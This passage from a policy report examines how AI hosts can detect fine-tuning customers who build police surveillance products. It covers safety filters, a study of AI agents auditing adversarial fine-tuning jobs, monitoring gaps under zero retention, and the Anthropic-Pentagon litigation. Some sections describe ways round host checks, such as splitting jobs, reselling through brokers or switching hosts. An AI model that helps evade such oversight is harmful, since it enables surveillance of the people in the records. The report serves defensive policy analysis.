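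For case A, the host can approve the job once the integrator agrees to keep drafts and shows that the department consented to the use of its reports. The approval should name the department, the product and the kind of output. An integrator that later sells the product to a second department would submit that department's contract but would not have to repeat the other steps.

Case B needs more attention after launch, because the harm depends on how staff treat the scores. A maximum waiting time means little if nobody measures the wait, so the host should ask for the actual times after three months, including the longest. It should also watch for a gradual change from ranking tips to ranking people. For example, an integrator might propose adding the past record of anyone named in a tip as a modest improvement in accuracy. A tip about someone with a long record would then move up the queue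 regardless of its content, and the department would have part of case C without having asked for it.

The unit that wants to score violent partners is a harder case because the host can't decide from the output alone. The host should ask what rule decides whom the unit may score, which teams will see the scores and what officers will do with a high one. If each request scores one person, the host can also check for other uses by counting requests, without reading them. If the unit handles 600 cases a year and the model has scored 9,000 people by December, somebody is using it for something else.

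The host should also recheck any approved case after a change of owner, a new agency or a sudden jump in volume. The integrator should have to report a new owner or agency itself. It could still lie in its signed description of the product, but the host would then have clear grounds to end the service.

### Cost, privacy and small customers

Checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), a think tank, argued in its comments on the State Department's draft that many companies are not equipped to judge whether a foreign agency is likely to use a product to violate human rights. It asked the government for more help.

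A large AI host would need far less staff time than a bank, because it can limit full reviews to a small group of customers. For example, if 1 per cent of its 50,000 fine-tuning customers serve police or similar agencies, and each review takes ten hours, that comes to 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. These figures are invented, but a big cloud company could afford the work even if it took ten times as long. A small host might find it cheaper to turn away every customer that serves police, including those with harmless products.

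EFF also answered the complaint that careful companies would lose business to careless ones. It pointed out that American companies have to compete without paying bribes, even though some foreign competitors pay them. That is a good argument for a law but a weaker one for the voluntary standards EFF preferred in 2011, because the ban on bribery also binds a company's American competitors. Enforcement also mattered for banks, which did not take their own duties very seriously until one of them had to pay.

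The privacy objection is strongest against identity checks. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that compulsory checks create stores of personal data that attract thieves. Some users have also criticised Persona over how long it keeps data. Checking the customer's purpose requires contracts and product descriptions instead of passports, so it adds much less to that risk. But a reviewer who opens the training data for case A will see information about victims and witnesses. The host should ask for a few examples with the names replaced, and look at the originals only if something seems wrong.

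Some cloud companies also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. This is valuable to a hospital, but with a police product it would leave the host only the paperwork to check. A host could reasonably refuse to provide confidential computing for police products.

Egan and Heim's threshold automatically exempts small customers, but a check on purpose can't exempt cheap jobs, because the model that produces the list in case C costs $100 to train. A filter that flagged all police records would also catch the wrong people, such as a public defender who tunes a model on police reports to find officers who reuse the same phrases, or a journalist studying traffic stops. Both have much the same data as the integrator. The host should judge the output and its likely effect on people, not whether the data includes police records.

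The provider should also give small applicants a short form, a date by which it will answer, and a way to appeal. Otherwise large contractors with compliance departments will get approval, while a two-person company with a better product may give up. Small police departments could leave most of the paperwork to the integrator.

### Sales through intermediaries

The security blog Errata Security (2015) made a more basic objection to EFF's proposal. Technology companies often sell through middlemen to reach markets they couldn't reach themselves, and a duty to know the final customer would break those channels. The seller also couldn't know the customer well enough. A small internet company might want equipment to defend itself against its own government, but the equipment would look the same as a surveillance product, and the company couldn't prove that it was not a front for that government.

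Buyers who hide behind resellers or fronts are a serious problem for equipment sellers, which can't track their products once they ship. A company that hosts a model is better placed because it keeps running the model. It can require a reseller to name each agency before giving it access, and it can stop the service as soon as it learns that a reseller's customer is a police force. Police departments seldom buy through fronts, since they have to account for public money.

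A private company between the integrator and the police is more likely to cause trouble. A data broker could order the model in case C, describe its customers as "businesses and institutions" and sell the list to any police department that wanted it. EFF's standards cover such indirect sales, even through several intermediaries, if the company should have known where the product would end up. The host therefore has to ask who will buy the output as well as who will run the model.

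An integrator could also split case C into jobs that each look harmless. It might tune one model to extract names, dates and types of incident from reports, and another to predict the next event in a sequence of codes. It could describe both jobs without mentioning that the product ranks people. If two hosts each run one of the jobs, neither sees the whole product, and American competition law may limit what they can tell each other. A single host is more likely to recognize the product's purpose if it asks about the finished product rather than the job, and checks the answer against the training data.

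## Checking the training data, testing the tuned model and watching its use

Microsoft and OpenAI check fine-tuning jobs automatically, but the checks they describe cover offensive or dangerous content, not the purpose of the customer's product. The model that ranks people in case C could pass all of them. The report-writing model in case A might be more likely to fail, because police reports describe violence.

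### From upload to suspension

In hosted fine-tuning, the training runs on the provider's machines, so the provider holds the data and the tuned weights. The customer first needs an account that allows fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer admits new customers to it.

The customer then uploads a file of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. One employee of the host could read all of a file that small. To check the 40,000 incident reports in the invented cases, the host would have to read a sample or use software.

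Microsoft's software checks the customer's training file before training begins. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the software finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing.

During training, OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so the customer can go back to an earlier one if the model has started to memorise its examples. A model that memorised incident reports could copy a witness's name from one report into another.

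Both companies then test the finished model. Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and measures how often its answers contain the same four kinds of content. The customer can't change the thresholds, and if the model fails, Microsoft won't deploy it or charge for the training. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own threshold, and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. It tells the customer which categories the model failed.

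Microsoft keeps only the result of these tests, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects the customer's data, but if a newspaper reported on a tuned model a year later, Microsoft would have no record of how the model had answered during testing.

Once the model is in use, the host monitors its prompts and outputs. Microsoft classifies them by type and severity of harm, then looks for patterns such as frequent severe content or repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged material, and an employee may step in if the result is uncertain. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft can suspend or end the service if the abuse continues.

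OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar process for GPT-5 and later models. A customer whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the integrator attaches a code for that user to each request. A police integrator could give every officer a code, so that OpenAI could cut off one officer without cutting off the whole department. But OpenAI recommends the codes but doesn't require them, and it currently has no way to unblock a code.

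OpenAI mentions only suspicious activity in biology and chemistry as grounds for such blocks. The models that customers can still tune also belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, so these checks may not apply to them.

### Why incident reports pass

None of Microsoft's four categories concerns surveillance. Eleven of OpenAI's 13 cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence, advice, propaganda and instructions for illicit acts. The other two are "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive", which OpenAI defines only as data of that kind "that violates our policies". OpenAI could apply these two to a list of residents with crime scores, but an integrator can't tell from the definitions whether it does.

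Most incident reports contain nothing that such filters flag. The filters are more likely to flag reports of assaults and suicides, since OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death or physical injury.

This makes the test more likely to flag case A than case B or C, which is the wrong order. The model in case A is supposed to write accurate accounts of stabbings, so it could fail a test for violent output, depending on where the host sets the threshold. The output is a priority in case B and a score next to a name in case C, and neither contains anything the test would catch. The earlier check might flag the training file for case C, but because the old narratives in it describe violence, as in case A, and not because the product ranks people.

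Live monitoring has the same gap if it looks only for hateful language or attempts to trick the model. A police department that scores every resident on Monday morning sends a long series of polite, similar requests that contain neither.

More sensitive detectors wouldn't necessarily help. *CANARY* (2026) presents one that examines a model's internal activity for traces of harmful training data. The researchers tuned a model on harmful medical advice, on text that gave it a harmless legal persona, and on random tokens. For the legal persona and the random tokens, the detector scored about 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. That is the correct result for a harmless persona. But a model that converts incident reports into numbers would probably look equally harmless, since the harm comes from how the police use the numbers.

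### Jobs that hosts block by mistake

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data is harmless. Hosts therefore have good reason to test the tuned model as well as check the training data. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned versions of two base models and found that tuning made safety test results less consistent.

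Some developers believe that OpenAI has blocked harmless jobs. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one complains that the company rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 mini that it had accepted for GPT-3.5. The developer had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and the model had flagged nothing. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes almost the same experience and asks whether OpenAI applied a hidden threshold to the file as a whole.

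Outsiders can't check either complaint without the files, and developers have a reason to call their own data clean. A third post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, is better evidence. A developer there tuned a model on questions about analysing data, paired with plans for answering them. The model passed OpenAI's safety tests, but a second one tuned with the same data and settings failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was OpenAI's.

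Three posts can't show how often jobs are blocked, since customers whose jobs go through have no reason to post, but they show how little a blocked customer may learn. The error message in the first two posts cites "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" without naming a rule. Those policies restrict policing and profiling, so the check might cover surveillance, but OpenAI doesn't document whether it does. A host that starts to screen for surveillance should name the clause it applied. Otherwise an integrator working on case A won't know whether to remove the witnesses' names or give up.

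### Auditing jobs with AI agents

An AI agent can examine a fine-tuning job more thoroughly than a filter can. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. The agent could read the training file, question the original and tuned models, run a standard set of harmful requests, and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

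The researchers tried this on 13 tuned models, eight of them harmful and designed to evade ordinary content filters, and five benign. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. A host that uses such an agent has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower score catches more harmful jobs but also flags more benign ones.

| What the auditor could do | Harmful jobs found, with 1% false alarms | Harmful jobs found, with 5% false alarms |
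| --- | --- | --- |
| Question the two models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the file and question the models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits and a supervising agent | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Use every tool | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the training file helped more than any other ability the researchers tested alone. Giving the agent more tools didn't always improve the results, partly because they also gave it more reasons to suspect benign models. Some of its suspicions were fair. For example, a model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful.

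The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is uncertain because it reflects one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five benign models. The models tuned by a large host's customers would also be far more varied than these five. Egler and colleagues conclude that the method needs more work before a provider can rely on it, since attackers would still often get past it.

None of the eight harmful models was a police product. The researchers told the agent to consider factors such as whether the tuned model still refused harmful requests. With those instructions, an agent would probably approve case C. A host could instead tell the agent to state what the model produces, whom the output is about and who is likely to use it. Answering those questions should be easier than catching an attacker, because an integrator with a lawful product usually has no reason to disguise its data. In case C, every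 training example shows a person's history and a prediction about that person.

The agent would also flag lenders, insurers and schools, which score people too. It would need information about each customer to tell them apart from police contractors.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if surveillance jobs are rare. Suppose a host runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and 500 of them are for surveillance. Its detector finds 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

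True alarms: 0.90 × 500 = 450

False alarms: 0.01 × 99,500 = 995

Share of alarms that are right: 450 / (450 + 995) = 31%

The detector also misses 50 surveillance jobs. If the host automatically blocked every job the detector flagged, it would block more than two harmless jobs for each surveillance job.

If p is the share of jobs that are for surveillance, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Because p is so small, reducing f helps much more than raising d. If a detector found all 500 surveillance jobs, still only 33 per cent of its alarms would be right. If it found 450 but wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other jobs, 82 per cent would be right.

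Egler and colleagues' best result at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would give 281 true alarms and 995 false ones, so 22 per cent of the alarms would be correct. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only about 6 per cent would be correct. These figures assume that the agent would detect surveillance jobs as often as it detected the harmful models in the experiment, which may not be true.

The host can improve these odds without changing the detector by asking every customer what the product is for. Suppose customers declare police work or something similar for 2,000 jobs, including 400 of the 500 surveillance jobs.

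| Jobs | Total | For surveillance | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared as police or similar work | 2,000 | 400 | 360 | 16 | 96% |
| All others | 98,000 | 100 | 90 | 979 | 8% |
| Together | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 995 | 31% |

An alarm about a declared police job is nearly always right. But the detector misses 40 of the 400 surveillance jobs in that group, so a person should review all 2,000 declared police jobs anyway. For other jobs, an alarm justifies asking the customer a question or looking at a few examples, but not blocking the job automatically.

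Even a false declaration is useful, because if it doesn't match the training file, the host can stop the job without first deciding whether the product counts as surveillance.

Human reviewers can consider information that isn't in the training file, such as the contract, the department's rules and the integrator's explanation. For jobs outside the declared group, the host would have 1,069 alarms to check, which at 20 minutes each would take one person about 356 hours, or some ten weeks. A reviewer who finds that eleven out of twelve alarms are false may start to dismiss them too quickly. The host could add a few known surveillance jobs to the queue to see whether reviewers still notice them.

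Microsoft already reviews uses of AI on this scale. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These were reviews before release, not audits of customers' fine-tuning jobs, but they suggest that a host of Microsoft's size could find the staff for such audits.

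### When the host keeps no records

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. These customers must then make sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so a company that builds OpenAI's models into police tools would have to supervise the departments that pay it.

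Zero retention doesn't cover fine-tuning. OpenAI keeps training files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. In case C, it could therefore have the file the integrator uploaded but no record of the people the finished model scored. For such a customer, the fine-tuning job may be the host's only good chance to find out what the product does.

Automated checks continue under zero retention, but they have examined each request separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). They could therefore miss surveillance of a whole town carried out through 30,000 requests, each of which covers one resident and may look routine. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that the customer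 controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were already testing the system.

A system like this could detect mass scoring if OpenAI gave it a category for surveillance. But OpenAI couldn't tell from an alert reading "surveillance, high" whether the user was a stalker or a police department with an approved product. It would have to ask the customer, who would decide what to show.

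When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software searches it for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them.

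This suits a bank that wants to know whether a thief is using its account. It is much less useful when the customer's own product is the problem, because the alert goes to the company that built the product. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention, but only for "their own internal business applications". A report-writing tool that an integrator sells to police departments doesn't seem to qualify.

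OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must notify the customer in writing first, and its staff may then read flagged content. A lawful police product, even an objectionable one, is unlikely to meet that standard.

### Government clouds and classified networks

Some government customers use a separate cloud with less monitoring. In mid-2025, Microsoft said that Azure Government, its cloud for American public agencies and their contractors, lacked some of the company's abuse-monitoring features. It said customers had to take reasonable measures to detect misuse themselves. The automatic content filters stayed on by default, but they screen for violence and hate, not surveillance. An immigration agency using this service could be the only party checking whether its own use broke Microsoft's rules.

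A host sees even less when the software runs on someone else's machines. In a statement about its work for Israel's defence ministry, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

Microsoft's first review of Israel's defense ministry, based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, found no breach of its terms. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, a use the review had missed. Microsoft ordered a second review and restricted the ministry's access the following month, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

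Monitoring is hardest on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet, so the provider's usual monitoring systems receive nothing from them. Only people with security clearance may look at the traffic, and they can't freely discuss it with colleagues who lack clearance. A provider that wants to enforce its policy there has to negotiate access before it delivers the model. It can still inspect a fine-tuning job run on its ordinary service, but an agency is unlikely to upload secret data there.

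### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates for closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, only customers who have used a tuned model within the previous 60 days have been able to create new fine-tuning jobs. From 6 January 2027, they will be unable to create them either.

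*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster". The quoted passages don't mention misuse. One developer on OpenAI's forum suspected that the company simply wanted to save money.

Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI. Voss thinks a small group of specialised companies is training models more than ever, while everyone else now works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. A typical police integrator is probably in the second group.

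Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models behind them. It has already done so for some, shutting down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. Since o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, that method has probably ended at OpenAI.

OpenAI has not announced an end date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, and it normally gives at least six months' notice. An integrator that tunes one of them in December 2026 could therefore use the tuned model until at least June 2027, unless safety or compliance concerns lead OpenAI to retire the base model sooner. OpenAI could still block a customer that breaks its policy during that time.

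The closure will remove only one way to build the products in the invented cases. An integrator can still build the product in case A with a long prompt and a newer model. OpenAI would then have no training file to inspect and would have to work out the product's purpose from the customer's application for approval and whatever traffic it can see. The closure may therefore leave OpenAI knowing less about police products than before.

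An integrator that still wants a tuned model can go to another host. Sawers names Google, which offers tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon, which offers tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. A version of case C on Bedrock would still break Anthropic's usage policy.

Microsoft was still promoting fine-tuning on its Foundry service in February 2026, and its documentation covers some OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. A customer OpenAI no longer accepts may therefore be able to tune an OpenAI model at Microsoft. Microsoft reserves each tuned model for the customer who made it, lets that customer delete it, and doesn't use the training data for general models without permission. Some fine-tuning features are previews, which have no service guarantee and which Microsoft advises against using in production, so a police department should hesitate to depend on them.

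An integrator can avoid these hosts' conditions by downloading an open-weight model and tuning it on its own machines, where no host will check the training data.

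## Government customers, exceptions and the demand for all lawful uses

A large government customer can often negotiate a provider's conditions instead of evading them. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further and told AI companies to drop their own limits on lawful uses. Anthropic kept two limits, one of them on surveillance. The dispute went to two federal courts, which disagreed about why the government had acted.

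### Terms written for governments

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company sign contracts that tailor its usage restrictions to the public mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers". Anthropic alone decides who gets such a contract, and the only criterion is whether it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms that the general policy addresses. The policy doesn't name these customers or commit Anthropic to publishing their terms.

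A lawsuit made one set of terms public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to these terms, so tailored restrictions can also apply when an agency gets a model through another company.

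OpenAI requires its approval for any law-enforcement use. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) sets out the principles behind its decisions. The company wrote them with its employees and an outside national-security expert, David Kris. OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. It also considers how democratic the government is, how well it protects individual rights, who oversees the agency and how risky the use is. If a government answers to its public and acts within the rule of law, OpenAI thinks that government should make the hard choices about privacy and force.

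OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", but unlike courts, which publish theirs, it promises to share its precedents only "with the company". Integrators and city councillors therefore can't look up whether OpenAI has approved a particular kind of product. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI announced an initiative to give public oversight bodies more expertise and better tools, but those bodies would also need to know what OpenAI has approved.

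### From refused contractors to an ultimatum

The first reported clash was over police work. In September 2025, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working for federal law-enforcement agencies. Unnamed Trump administration officials told Semafor that Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance restricted agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. They complained that the ban was vague and that Anthropic could interpret it as broadly as it liked. Only the officials' account of these refusals is public, and it doesn't identify the products the contractors wanted to build.

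That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

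Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed two reasons for the surveillance ban to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. The first was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The second was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon could test the second claim itself, but the disagreement over the first was about whether the law is good enough.

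Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from supplying sensitive military systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. During the talks he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

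Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon issued the designation on 3 March, under two statutes. Agencies with no part in the dispute also complied with the president's order. At DHS, which includes ICE and the Secret Service, the leadership gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools for all users.

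### The companies that accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. News outlets reported in February that it would let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. The contract isn't public, so it is unclear whether it limits surveillance beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI also announced three "red lines", saying its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

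Many readers couldn't see how a contract could permit everything lawful and still contain red lines. Users and employees protested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the first agreement looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March he published an additional clause. EFF reported that under this clause, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI has published excerpts from the contract, but for much of the rest the public had to rely on social-media posts by its staff. The Intercept (2026) criticised these posts as a poor basis for checking the company's claims.

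### What the California court decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under one of the two statutes to go directly to an appeals court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary injunction on 26 March that stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the designations. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

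The first ground was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions on public questions, including opinions it expresses in a contract negotiation. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government could not show that it would have done the same to a company that had refused the clause quietly.

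The second ground was due process. The government had called Anthropic a threat and shut it out of federal work without showing it the evidence or letting it respond. Lin thought a chance to respond could have made a difference, because Michael's memo relied on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

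The third ground was administrative law. The statute at issue, section 3252 of the code on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, its negotiator, instead of the intelligence official the regulations specify. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had no legal basis, as the government's lawyers conceded.

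Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Its claims against some agencies also failed because those agencies had taken no final action, or no action at all. The ruling left the Pentagon "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and does not oblige a government to buy a model on the supplier's terms. The Pentagon may still ask for an all-lawful-uses clause and, if the supplier refuses, end the contract by lawful means. Judge Lin did not decide whether mass surveillance of Americans would be legal, or whether Anthropic was right to refuse to help with it.

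The government appealed the March injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other court ruled. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

### The second case, in Washington

The Pentagon's other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

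On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

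The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. On the question of notice, it held that the Pentagon had reason to act quickly and that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards. Hegseth considered the company's objections and rejected them on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took it to mean deliberate deception, which would not cover an openly stated contract term. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording indicated a narrower kind of threat.

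The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin had the better evidence for a mixed motive, since Hegseth and Michael themselves complained about Anthropic's public statements. The D.C. Circuit's account explains the timing well, because the Pentagon set a deadline for the clause and acted when that deadline passed.

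For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors supply, but it cannot forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated work. Some contractors may stop using it anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that companies assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A company that sells software to both the Pentagon and the police might then drop Claude from its police products too, though no court has required it to.

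On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to the rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

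### Comparing the surveillance clauses

| | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | OpenAI's Pentagon contract, as amended | OpenAI's principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Restrictions tailored to the customer | All lawful purposes | OpenAI judges each use |
| Limit on surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | No mass domestic surveillance, meaning "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring |
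| Who is protected | "Americans" | "U.S. persons and nationals" | Everyone within the government's jurisdiction |

OpenAI's contract clause is broader than Anthropic's in one respect. It doesn't contain the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American whom the Pentagon decides to watch. But it has two qualifications that Anthropic's ban lacks, "consistent with applicable laws" and "intentionally". EFF objected that the government doesn't understand the first to rule out domestic surveillance. The second is a problem because when American intelligence agencies monitor a foreigner abroad, they also collect that person's messages to and from Americans. They call this collection incidental, and an agency could argue that a model searching those messages isn't intentionally surveilling Americans.

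OpenAI's explanations don't make clear how far the limit goes beyond the law. In a statement published by Amnesty International in June, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the severe harms covered by its ban on *illegal* activity. If the ban covers only illegal surveillance, all it adds to an all-lawful-uses clause is the right to complain of a breach. Anthropic had refused the clause because it was worried about lawful surveillance.

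Anthropic's wording is stricter, but the company couldn't enforce it. The Pentagon's version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or how the department used the model. OpenAI criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in such work and argued that its own combination of safeguards was better. The criticism is fair of Anthropic's Pentagon terms. However, the public can't test whether OpenAI's safeguards would recognise surveillance of Americans, which may look like any other analysis of names, phone numbers and places.

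A provider that discovered a breach might also find it hard to end the contract. A commenter under a copy of *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a blog post by an OpenAI researcher, quoted the procurement law expert Jessica Tillipman. She wrote that a contractor usually can't end a government contract even if the government breaches it, though some types of agreement leave room to negotiate that right. A provider should therefore write down in advance when it may suspend the service.

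### What "mass", "domestic" and "lawful" leave open

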